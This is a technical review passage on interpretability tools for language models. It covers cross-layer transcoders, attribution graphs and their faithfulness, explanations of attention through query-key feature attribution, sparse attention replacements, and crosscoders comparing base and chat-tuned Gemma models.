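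Even in the better Qwen graphs, about 38% of the influence starts at error nodes, which have no causes in the graph. The gaps are largest in the middle layers. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer the same number of active features, the CLT left more than 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 unexplained, compared with under 12% in the first few layers. Letting the CLT allocate the features across layers reduced the unexplained variance in the middle layers by less than two percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues find their more abstract features mainly in the middle layers, so the errors may hide some of the steps people most want to see.

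Still, the graphs show what they leave out more precisely than most explanations do, since each error node has a position and a measured effect. The simplified diagrams that researchers draw from the graphs are less explicit about what they omit. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score these diagrams, because they often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that detect a math problem.

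A harsher test uses the full replacement model, which has no error nodes and does not freeze attention. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, it matched the original model's next-token prediction on 50% of prompts. The prompts came from the Pile, a public collection of text, and the researchers kept only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excluded easy tokens, so the match on ordinary text would probably be higher. Barez and colleagues still quote the figure of about 50% in their survey of November 2026.

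How closely a replacement model matches the original depends on the setting. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement model of Qwen 3 (0.6B), but it uses a different model, different transcoders and its own prompts. In a vision model, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* found that both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders performed almost as well as the original when they replaced only late layers, but did worse when they replaced every layer for all tokens.

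The match rate is a poor measure of any single graph, because one error anywhere can change the predicted token. Better predictions also don't guarantee better graphs. In their 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues report that training transcoders further on the replacement model's final output brought that output closer to the original model's without raising the replacement score. Draye and colleagues tried to optimize the replacement score directly, but training became unstable.

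### Interactions the graph keeps and loses

Because each feature has a threshold, the graph represents one kind of interaction, but only among features that are active on the prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress a group of "can't answer" features. A graph for a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan leaves out this group because it is inactive, even though its inactivity is part of why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found the group by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They can add inactive features to a graph if they already suspect that those features matter, but they have no general way to find the important ones among tens of millions. Removing one feature might also push another over its threshold, as with genes that back each other up, and the graph would not show that this could happen.

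The graph leaves out the interactions that determine which tokens attention heads attend to. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The graph's edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output show where the name came from, but not why a head attended to it. The usual explanation for this kind of copying is that the word before the earlier "Sally" was also "Aunt". The researchers consider their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

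As Mitchell's 2023 essay uses the terms, the graph combines the dictionary with the attention heads but does not integrate them. The two can be combined by simple addition only because the researchers have fixed the attention patterns, through which the dictionary and the heads interact.

### Testing predictions in the original network

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers have to check the graph's predictions in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how the later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence that the graph assigns to each pair of features, and found a rank correlation of 0.72.

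Some of this agreement was probably to be expected. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from fixed weights, so an intervention is almost certain to confirm it. If the graph shows A activating B, B activating C, and C raising the output, then suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B, and the informative test is whether C and the output also weaken.

In an addition problem, the confirmed predictions cover which part of the answer changes, but not the exact answer. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed and the approximate size stayed, as the graph implies. Using the remaining digit twice would explain the 8 (from 9 + 9), but it would also give 92 (from 6 + 6)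 when the 9 is suppressed, and the model answered 91.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same change in both models at one token position and compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the actual change is $v$ and the predicted change is $w$, with an angle $\theta$ between them, then even the best rescaling of $w$ leaves an error of

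$$\min_{\alpha}\frac{\|v-\alpha w\|^2}{\|v\|^2}=1-\cos^2\theta$$

For a cosine of 0.8 this is 0.36. The observed 0.4 is close, so after one layer the replacement model gets the size of the change roughly right and most of the error is in its direction.

The errors compound over several layers. The direction becomes gradually less accurate, but the size can become very inaccurate, which Ameisen and colleagues attribute to the frozen normalization. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs better but showed signs of responding slightly less faithfully, so a lower reconstruction error is not evidence of a more faithful mechanism. Compared with the CLTs, per-layer transcoders had similar cosine scores and lower squared error after one layer, but in the largest dictionaries their squared error then grew slightly faster.

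The case studies look more successful than these measurements, partly because their tests are more lenient. Researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, try several layer ranges and keep the one with the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little, so they reverse its sign or multiply it further. They then check only whether other groups rise or fall, although the graph also predicts the size of the change. They also freeze the original model's attention in these experiments, as in the "DAG" tests.

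These results support using the graphs to form hypotheses about particular steps, which is how Ameisen and colleagues describe most of their work. The results don't show that a whole graph is correct, and a graph's predictions are least reliable for effects that pass through many layers.

### Features that skip a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that CLTs can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps, and that the usual sparsity penalties encourage this.

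A hypothetical network is given a city and names the capital of its state. When the residual stream contains Dallas, the layer 1 MLP writes a vector for Texas. The layer 2 MLP reads that vector and writes one for Austin. Both vectors have length 1.

A CLT can copy this with two features, one that turns Dallas into Texas and another that turns Texas into Austin. But it can also use a single feature at layer 1 that detects Dallas, writes Texas to the first MLP's output and writes Austin to the second's. Both versions reconstruct the two outputs perfectly. If all activations and the constant $c$ in the CLT's penalty are 1, their penalties (before the overall weight $\lambda$) are

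$$\text{two steps: } 2\tanh(1)\approx 1.52, \qquad \text{shortcut: } \tanh(\sqrt{2})\approx 0.89$$

Training therefore favors the shortcut, even though the shortcut needs a separate feature for every city in Texas and the faithful version can reuse one feature for the state. The penalty depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many exist, and a large dictionary has room for many city features.

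A graph of the shortcut has an edge from Dallas to Austin but none from Texas to Austin. It has no errors, so its replacement score is perfect. Suppressing the Dallas feature in the original network removes Austin from the output, as the graph predicts. The mistake becomes visible only when someone replaces Texas with California between the two layers. The original network then outputs Sacramento, but the graph still predicts Austin. A per-layer transcoder can't take this shortcut, because a feature at layer 1 can't write to the output of layer 2. It could still make a related mistake if its layer 2 feature detected Dallas instead of Texas.

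The conference paper tests whether this happens in training, using a two-layer network built by hand. The first layer checks whether the inputs in each of two pairs differ, and the second combines the answers. With enough features and a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. The network had only 16 possible inputs, so memorizing them was unusually easy.

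Transcoders can also be unfaithful within one layer. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained ordinary transcoders on a network that computes the absolute value of each entry of its input separately, and they recovered this mechanism easily. He then made one input, with 1 in the first three entries and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that responded to this whole input and produced the whole output, using one active feature instead of three.

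The difference appears when the input changes slightly. Suppose the memorizing feature computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and writes the result to all three places, and that no other feature is active. For $(1,1,1)$ it correctly gives $(1,1,1)$. If $x_2$ drops to 0.5, the original network gives $(1,0.5,1)$, but the transcoder gives $(0.5,0.5,0.5)$. Olah penalized such differences by training the transcoder to match how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. This removed the memorizing feature, but some other features remained slightly distorted. He describes the work as very preliminary.

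It is harder to show that CLTs skip steps in real language models, because nobody knows the correct circuits. In GPT-2 small, the researchers who built the two-layer network found that the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In CLT graphs for Gemma 2 (2B), nearly all the contributions to the most likely token came from the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs they accumulated steadily with depth.

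They also compared the two kinds of graph for a passage of the MIT software license that Gemma completes with "sell". In the per-layer graph, features for lists of present-tense verbs help produce the word, which suggests that the model uses general grammar as well as memory. The CLT graph has no such features, which suggests that the model uses memory alone. The verb features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling". This is good evidence that they describe something the model uses. But the researchers acknowledge that the passage could still be mostly memorized, as the CLT graph suggests.

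Some readers replied that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, answered that two circuits can give the same output for every input and still work differently, just as one can multiply by repeated addition or by the method taught in school. The Texas example supports him, because replacing Texas with California inside the network would distinguish the two versions even if no question about a city ever did.

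Zhuo and colleagues' newer results only partly fit the GPT-2 pattern. In their CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, the number of active features peaks in the middle layers rather than the first, at about 14 in layer 16 of the version with a single limit. But layer 3 has nearly as many, although it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer has fewer than one on average. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to how easily early layers can write to later ones. The counts can't show whether those early features carry one piece of information forward, as intended, or skip a calculation, and the paper includes no interventions to distinguish the two.

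Lange and his colleagues suggest penalizing a feature's vector at each layer separately. In the Dallas example, adding up the two lengths inside the $\tanh$ would raise the shortcut's penalty to only $\tanh(2)\approx 0.96$, well below 1.52. A fix would probably have to either stop the penalty from leveling off or limit how many layers a feature can write to.

Researchers can also test directly for an intermediate step. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses per-layer transcoders to study sentences in which Qwen 3 has to write "an" because it is about to write "accountant". In the graph for the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activate features for the article. Boosting the "accountant" features made "an" more likely, but much less so when the researchers held all other features fixed, so much of the effect passed through intermediate features rather than directly to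 the output.

### Which kind of integration this is

The edges of a CLT graph combine by something close to what Mitchell calls a mechanical rule, adding up like forces on a body. In her later terms, this is only combination. The dictionary is closer to a local theoretical unification, because a CLT puts the MLPs of all layers into one model of limited scope, as Leibold and colleagues did with predation and resources in a food web. Mitchell warns that unification can hide differences between cases. In a CLT graph, for example, a feature that merely persists through ten layers can look the same as one that replaces a ten-step calculation.

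Concrete integration, as in the Lake Erie project, would require more. A CLT graph is like a lake model that takes the currents as measured. Such a model can explain where the nutrients went last summer, but it can't predict what would happen if warmer water changed the currents. Researchers come closer to concrete integration when they go beyond a single graph, as Ameisen and colleagues did by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin and following up with interventions. The integration then happens across the whole investigation, which uses the graph as one of its partial models.

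Lindsey and colleagues seem to see it this way in their review, where they expect interpretability to need a "patchwork" of models at different levels, as in biology. Addition shows why one dictionary may not be enough. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. The graph for 36 + 59 instead contains features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The review's explanation is that training rewards transcoders for preserving information but not geometry, so they can "shatter" a structure like the helix into separate pieces.

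Part of the reason for the table is that a feature applies a threshold to a sum of its inputs. Suppose one feature tried to detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5, directly from features for the two numbers. Its values $p$ before the threshold would satisfy

$$p(1{+}4)+p(2{+}3)=p(1{+}3)+p(2{+}4)$$

because both sides contain the same four numbers in the same positions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which is wrong. The CLT therefore needs an intermediate step, and the lookup features provide it. Ameisen and colleagues think their features may show the trigonometric method at different levels of precision. If so, a full account of how the model adds would have to relate the helix to the table, and the graph contains only the table.

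## Adding an account of attention

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph takes attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added an explanation of the patterns four months after the graphs first appeared. The study is the closest thing so far to a practical test of integration, because attention is where a dictionary's features interact with the rest of the network.

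### What an edge hides

An edge between features at two different words sums everything that attention heads carried from the first word to the second. It doesn't show which heads were involved or why they attended to the first word.

Finding the heads responsible is hard because the number of possible paths between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. At each layer, information can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the heads, so a model with 12 heads per layer has 13 options at each. Across six layers, that gives $13^6$, or about 4.8 million, possible sequences, and more if one also counts the intermediate positions a path can pass through.

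The graph's edges are calculated with a backward pass, which can add up all these paths using little compute but returns only the total. Kamath and colleagues point out that CLTs don't remove the problem, but they think a search algorithm might someday pick out the important paths.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

A head's attention pattern comes from its scores, one for each pair of positions. Leaving aside the usual scaling, a score is the dot product of a query, computed from the residual stream $h_t$ at the position that attends, and a key, computed from the stream $h_{t'}$ at a position it might attend to. Both are linear functions of the stream, so one matrix can do the work of two:

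$$S_{t,t'} = (W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_{t'}) = h_t^{\top}W_{QK}\,h_{t'}, \qquad W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$$

Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has decomposed the stream at both positions. Each stream is then a sum of active features, the SAE's constant $b$ and its error $e$:

$$h_t=\sum_i z_i v_i + b + e_t, \qquad h_{t'}=\sum_j z'_j v_j + b + e_{t'}$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ and $z'_j$ are activations at the two positions. Substituting these sums into the score gives

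$$\begin{aligned} S_{t,t'} ={}& \sum_{i,j} z_i z'_j\,\big(v_i^{\top}W_{QK}v_j\big) + \sum_i z_i\,v_i^{\top}W_{QK}(b+e_{t'}) \\ &+ \sum_j z'_j\,(b+e_t)^{\top}W_{QK}v_j + (b+e_t)^{\top}W_{QK}(b+e_{t'}) \end{aligned}$$

The first sum has one term for every pair of a query feature and a key feature. Each remaining term involves the constant or an error. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution. With 100 features active at each position, a single score has $102\times102$, or 10,404, terms, so the researchers sort them by size and read the largest. If the model normalizes the stream before it reaches the head, they first replace that step with a linear approximation.

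The terms add up to the exact score even if the SAE is poor, because the sum includes the errors. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the features are good, as with the error nodes in a CLT graph. The factor in brackets depends only on the weights, like the alignment between two transcoder features.

Each term is a product, so it can represent an interaction that a CLT graph leaves out. If a query feature has an activation of 2, a key feature has an activation of 3, and the factor from the weights is 0.5, the pair adds $2\times3\times0.5=3$ to the score. Removing either feature alone lowers the score by 3, so the two separate losses sum to 6, twice the pair's contribution, which no list of fixed contributions, one per feature, could predict.

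### Three ways to find the heads

QK attribution explains why a given head attended where it did. It is useful only if the researcher knows which heads mattered for the edge in question. To find out, Kamath and colleagues placed features so close together that no path between two neighboring ones could pass through more than one head. They experimented with three designs:

| Design | Attention | MLPs | Main cost |
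|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoders | A sparse replacement whose features move between positions | Transcoders | Errors accumulate from layer to layer |
| SAEs on attention outputs | The original heads, with SAE features for what they write | Transcoders | Errors accumulate from layer to layer |
| SAEs on the residual stream at every layer | The original heads | The original MLPs | Effects through MLPs are no longer linear |

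A multi-token transcoder does for an attention layer roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP. Each of its features detects something at one token position and writes something at another, using a fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns to move information between the two.

The first two designs rebuild the stream from the reconstructed outputs of its components, so errors accumulate with every layer. Kamath and colleagues found that error nodes came to dominate the graphs. They adopted the third design, an SAE on the residual stream, which reconstructs the whole stream afresh at each layer.

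The graph has no transcoders, however, so it has the problem that Dunefsky and colleagues introduced them to avoid. Effects through an MLP pass through the original neurons and are estimated with a gradient, which describes only how the MLP would respond to a very small change on this particular prompt. The graph is also not built from a replacement model. Its edges use the SAEs' decoder directions, and the encoders only determine which features are active.

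An edge between features in adjacent layers now has three parts: what stayed in the residual stream, what passed through the MLP and what the heads carried. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the heads' part is

$$\sum_{h} z_s z_t\,\big(v_t^{\top}O_hV_hv_s\big)\,A^{h}_{t\leftarrow s}$$

$V_h$ maps the source's direction to head $h$'s value vector, and $O_h$ writes the result into the residual stream at the target's position. $A^{h}_{t\leftarrow s}$ measures how strongly the head attends from the target's position to the source's. Each term in the sum is one head's loading on the edge.

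A loading can differ greatly from an attention weight. If both activations are 1, a head with attention weight 0.9 and an alignment of 0.1 between its output and the target has a loading of 0.09, while a head with weight 0.3 and alignment 2 has a loading of 0.6. Choosing between the heads by attention weight alone would therefore pick the one with the smaller loading.

### Aunts, antonyms and multiple choice

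A CLT graph explains almost nothing about some prompts, including the text about Aunt Sally, which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues traced the edges into the output in the new graph and found that a small set of heads carried them. According to their QK attributions, these heads combined two heuristics. At the final "Aunt", they attended to names of any kind, and more specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle.

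Other heads had already marked "Sally" as such a name by carrying information from "Aunt" one word forward. These heads' attention scores came mostly from features for first names in the query and features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", in the key.

To test this account, the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads compute their keys. This didn't change the information the heads would move from "Sally", so any effect had to come from a change in where they attended. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This tests attention better than the "DAG" example, where the researchers held the attention patterns fixed.

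The researchers had to edit between about 3% and 10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the patterns of the remaining heads, they had to edit fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later one starts. If that is right, someone who removes a single head could wrongly conclude that it plays no part, as can happen in gene knockout experiments.

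Most scores have more than one cause. In a similar text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends with "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key. Independently, features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The cross-pairs, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, contributed little. The constant term in the query also gave the heads a general tendency to attend to names.

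Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) support this picture with a different method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They split the query-key space into low-dimensional components, many of them interpretable, and find that attention scores are high when query and key features align within these components.

In the antonym case, Haiku completes a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (large), and its CLT graph has edges from features for "small" to features for "large". Researchers at Anthropic had suspected that certain heads invert a word's meaning, but they could not check this from the graph. The head loadings showed that a limited group of heads did carry these edges.

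Suppressing the "opposite" features in those heads' queries made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict the original adjective, "petit", or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing features for adjectives in the keys had a similar but weaker effect. The heads apparently depend on a signal at the end of the prompt that the next word should be an opposite.

In the multiple-choice case, Haiku has to pick the year World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865, and answers "B". The CLT graph simply connects the letter B in the question to the letter B in the answer. QK attribution revealed "correct answer" features on the text of option B. The relevant heads tend to attend to these features on any prompt, and more strongly when the context requires a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features on option B and, in further experiments, also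 injected them into the text of A or C. They report that these tests validated the mechanism.

The graph explains less about why option B has those features. They seem to depend on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for the end of the war in the question, but error nodes hide what passed between the two places. The account therefore explains how the model finds the option marked as correct, but only begins to explain how it identifies 1945 as the year the war ended.

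The best case for including attention is an example where the features alone are misleading. Haiku says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. The researchers traced both answers to fairly similar features on the word "banana" and found no difference between those features that would explain the opposite answers. The difference was in which attention heads carried the information. One group, which they call concordance heads, carried it when the color fitted, and another group, the discordance heads, carried it when the color did not.

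Pairing banana with yellow raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, and pairing banana with red did the reverse. When the researchers replaced some of the "yellow" in these heads' queries with "red" on the yellow prompt, attention shifted from one group to the other and the answer flipped to no. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The researchers found no clear evidence in either task that the model works out the right answer and then compares it with the one given, although they had expected it to.

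### Competition and position

QK attribution explains a score, but the attention pattern depends on how that score compares with the scores at other positions. Suppose a head gives "Sally" a score of 2 and the only other available word a score of 0. The softmax then assigns "Sally" a weight of about 0.88. If a third word has a score of 3, the weight on "Sally" drops to about 0.26, though its score and the explanation of that score have not changed.

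A complete explanation would therefore also include why the other positions scored lower. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the attributions at those positions, including the negative ones, but they have to find the important ones by hand. In their 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues list a related open question for attribution graphs in general, which explain why a model behaved one way but not why it didn't behave differently.

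Word order is also missing from the examples. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later Aunt Ruth, a model completing "Aunt" should probably prefer the more recent name, but the features for names of aunts would match both. Many models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so $W_{QK}$ changes with the distance between the words, and part of the score depends on information that isn't in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues say that QK attribution can accommodate the common ways of encoding position, but they left the role of position in these examples for later work.

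The labels for heads also call for some caution, because the researchers named heads for what they did on the prompt under study and do not expect them to do only that on other text. The researchers intervened only on features and heads they had selected for their high scores. For whole graphs, they report no figure comparable to the correlation of 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues reported for theirs.

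### Integration or exchange

This mostly counts as integration if the partial models are a dictionary and the attention heads. A CLT graph only combines the two, but QK attribution describes their interaction term by term. Its predictions about changed attention also held in the original network, at least in the cases tested.

The graphs that explain attention use SAEs instead of transcoders, so they gain an account of the attention heads but lose the general account of the MLPs. They describe how the MLPs behave only on the particular input being studied. The SAEs also introduce their own distortions. In the constructed two-dimensional example, sending contributions through a single SAE feature changed their sizes, and these graphs send every contribution through SAE features at every layer.

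The second design in the table would have kept both kinds of dictionary. It had no obvious conceptual flaw, since SAE features for attention outputs and transcoder features for MLP outputs describe different additions to the residual stream, so using both would not count anything twice. It failed because the errors were too large. Better dictionaries might reduce them enough for the design to work, whereas no improvement in the SAEs would make an MLP linear.

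### Replacing attention and MLPs together

When Lindsey and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had reproduced the attention method on an open model. Other researchers have kept the transcoders and dealt with attention differently.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace each attention layer with a module called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). They suspect that heads, like neurons, mix several functions together, so Lorsa divides a layer's heads into many more units, few of which are active at once. Some of these units are cleaner versions of heads that researchers already knew, including the induction heads that copy names like "Sally". The first version of the paper appeared in April 2025, before Kamath and colleagues published their method.

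Shi and colleagues describe a method that divides a network's weights, not its activations, into small components. Some of these components can span several heads, which gives some independent reason to doubt that the head is the right unit. The method's developers have tried it only on a small four-layer language model.

He and colleagues also trained Lorsa and transcoders together on a two-layer transformer, so that every attention layer and every MLP had a sparse replacement. This produced a clear graph of induction, including the query and key features that drove it. They found no behaviors more interesting than induction and attribute this to the limited abilities of such a small model. Recovering a known mechanism is a sensible first check, but errors have little opportunity to accumulate over two layers, so the result doesn't show whether the combination would work in a deep network.

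The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since built what it calls complete replacement models for a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes the team's graphs, in which Lorsa features and transcoder features are separate kinds of node. For each Lorsa feature, a reader can look up which query and key features contributed most to its attention, alone or in pairs. In form, the graphs provide what the SAE graphs lacked by joining a transcoder account of the MLPs to an explanation of attention. But Neuronpedia gives no reconstruction error, replacement score or test of faithfulness for the combined model, so readers can't tell whether the team has solved the problem of accumulating errors or accepted it.

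Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the network instead of the tools. They add a gate to every link between two positions in every attention head. The gate opens with a probability that depends on the attention score, and a closed gate blocks the link. Further training minimizes the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss near its original level. In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the links remained active, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44% remained active, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

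The researchers trained CLTs on both the original and the sparse GPT-2, with replacement scores above 0.8. These scores take the attention patterns as given, so they measure only how well the CLTs account for the MLPs. To measure each head's contribution to an edge, the researchers calculated the edge's total weight and subtracted the part carried by paths that avoid that head. This works for features many layers apart, so they could keep the CLTs and didn't need SAEs. One drawback is that a path through two heads counts toward both, so the heads' contributions can add up to more than the edge's total weight.

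Across ten graphs, 90% of an edge's attribution came from, on average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original. The calculation for one graph took minutes instead of hours. When the models completed a sentence about the opposite of "large", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

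Draye and colleagues then traced the queries and keys of these five heads back to CLT features, which puts features, heads and the causes of attention into one graph. They consider the result consistent with the antonym case in Haiku. The match is loose because the "opposite" features in their model mainly affected the keys, while Kamath and colleagues got their largest effect by suppressing "opposite" features in the queries. The two studies used different models and languages, so both results could be right.

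The sparse model also differs from the model that most people would want explained. It predicts text almost as well as the original, but the two may work differently. On a task that required copying a letter, Draye and colleagues needed 9 heads to account for 90% of the sparse model's preference for the right answer, and 61 to account for the same share of the original's. Some of the extra heads may be redundant, or the original may do the task differently. To explain an answer from its own model, a company would have to deploy the sparse version or show that both versions reach that answer in the same way.

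## Putting several dictionaries into one analysis

Some researchers use an SAE and a transcoder in the same analysis for different purposes. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) uses one SAE on the residual stream at layer 20 of a Gemma 2 model, another at layer 21, and a transcoder between them. The SAE features show what was present before and after the step, and the transcoder features connect the two.

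### A transcoder between two SAEs

Each SAE has about 65,000 features and the transcoder about 16,000. Many SAE features respond to punctuation or formatting, so Winnicki and colleagues first narrowed the list by comparing each feature's activity on a biology textbook with its activity on history and geology textbooks. They kept the features that seemed to represent biological concepts.

They then computed an edge from each source feature $a$ at layer 20 to each target feature $b$ at layer 21. On token $i$, its weight is

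$$E_{i,a\to b}=\sum_k g_{i,a}\,(d_a\cdot r_k)^+\;t_{i,k}\;(w_k\cdot e_b)^+\,g_{i,b}$$

Here $d_a$ is the source feature's decoder vector and $e_b$ is the target feature's encoder vector. Transcoder feature $k$ reads along $r_k$, writes along $w_k$ and has activation $t_{i,k}$. Each $g$ is 1 if its SAE feature is active and 0 otherwise, and the plus sign sets negative alignments to zero. The edge for a sentence is the sum of the weights over its tokens.

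This is a sensible way to relate the dictionaries because it doesn't depend on similar labels and it treats the transcoder features as steps between SAE features rather than as rival causes.

But the edge weights don't measure contributions, because they ignore how active the source feature is. Suppose a transcoder feature has an activation of 2 and an alignment of 1 with the target, so it adds 2 to the target's value. Source A has an activation of 3 and an alignment of 0.5 with the transcoder feature, so it contributes 1.5 of that 2. Source B has an activation of 0.5 and an alignment of 1, so it contributes 0.5. The formula gives A an edge of $0.5\times2\times1=1$ and B an edge of $1\times2\times1=2$. B therefore ranks above A, although A contributes three times as much, and the edges add up to 3 instead of 2.

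Setting negative alignments to zero also removes all suppression, such as the way familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An edge requires the target feature to be active, but it doesn't require the transcoder to have activated it. If the residual stream carried a concept from layer 20 to layer 21, the graph could still show an edge from a transcoder feature that wrote a little in the same direction.

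The transcoder's position in the graph may also be wrong. Winnicki and colleagues describe it as a map from the residual stream at layer 20 to layer 21, but an ordinary transcoder predicts the output of one MLP. The Gemma 2 SAEs they used read the stream after a layer's MLP has written to it. If their transcoder is an ordinary one for the MLP in layer 20, its output is already part of what the source SAE reads, so the graph has the steps in the wrong order.

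The paper's numerical tests use a different graph, which connects SAE features that tend to occur together and doesn't use the transcoder. In the sentence-level version, 87% of the edge weight joins features associated with the same chapter of the textbook. This is partly expected, since the filter had already favored features that concentrate in particular chapters. For the transcoder graph, Winnicki and colleagues show readable examples but report no interventions. They describe that graph as stronger than a correlation, but not as a literal claim about the model's causal structure.

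Readable examples are weak support for stronger claims about a feature. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, and they hold that anyone claiming to explain a network's computation must intervene on the feature and measure how behavior changes. They also cite SAEs that scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

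The transcoder graph also ends at SAE features rather than at an output, so it describes the model's activity on a sentence but doesn't explain a behavior. Winnicki and colleagues consider attribution-based edges the most important improvement. These edges would correct the ranking of A and B, but researchers would still have to test them in the original network.

### What chat training changed

A crosscoder that compares two models answers a different kind of question. Companies usually make a chat model by fine-tuning a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 (2B) and its chat version. Each feature has one activation and two decoder vectors, $d^{\text{base}}$ and $d^{\text{chat}}$. Their relative lengths give a score:

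$$\Delta=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A feature that both models use equally scores 0.5, and one with no decoder vector for the base model scores 1. Researchers had interpreted features with scores near 1 as concepts the model learned in fine-tuning. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 of these "chat-only" features, but most of them were also present in the base model.

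Minder and colleagues trace the mistake to the sparsity penalty, which grows with the length of each decoder vector. They call one of its effects complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature with activation 1 really contributes a vector of length $c$ to one model's stream, and the crosscoder represents it with a vector of length $m$ in the same direction. Training minimizes

$$(c-m)^2+\lambda m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\max(0,\;c-\lambda/2)$$

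With $\lambda=0.4$, a contribution of 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.8, which does little harm, but a contribution of 0.15 in the base model shrinks to 0. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, and its contribution in the base model becomes part of the reconstruction error.

The other effect, latent decoupling, occurs because the penalty can be the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. If a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to each model, a shared feature adds $1+1=2$ to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that always fire together also add 2, and they reconstruct both models just as well. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and the researchers found such pairs with identical directions.

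A test called Latent Scaling detects these errors. It finds the multiple of a feature's chat vector that best fits the base model's activations, and divides it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. The test reveals shrinkage when applied to the reconstruction errors, and decoupling when applied to the reconstructions.

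The second crosscoder uses a training method called BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text. A feature can therefore keep a small contribution in the base model, and a duplicated concept uses up two places instead of one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test. The standard crosscoder had similar problems on chat models from the Llama 3 family and on models that other researchers had fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

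Minder and colleagues then checked whether the features affect behavior. They added chat features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response and 59% over whole responses, with almost no difference between the two crosscoders.

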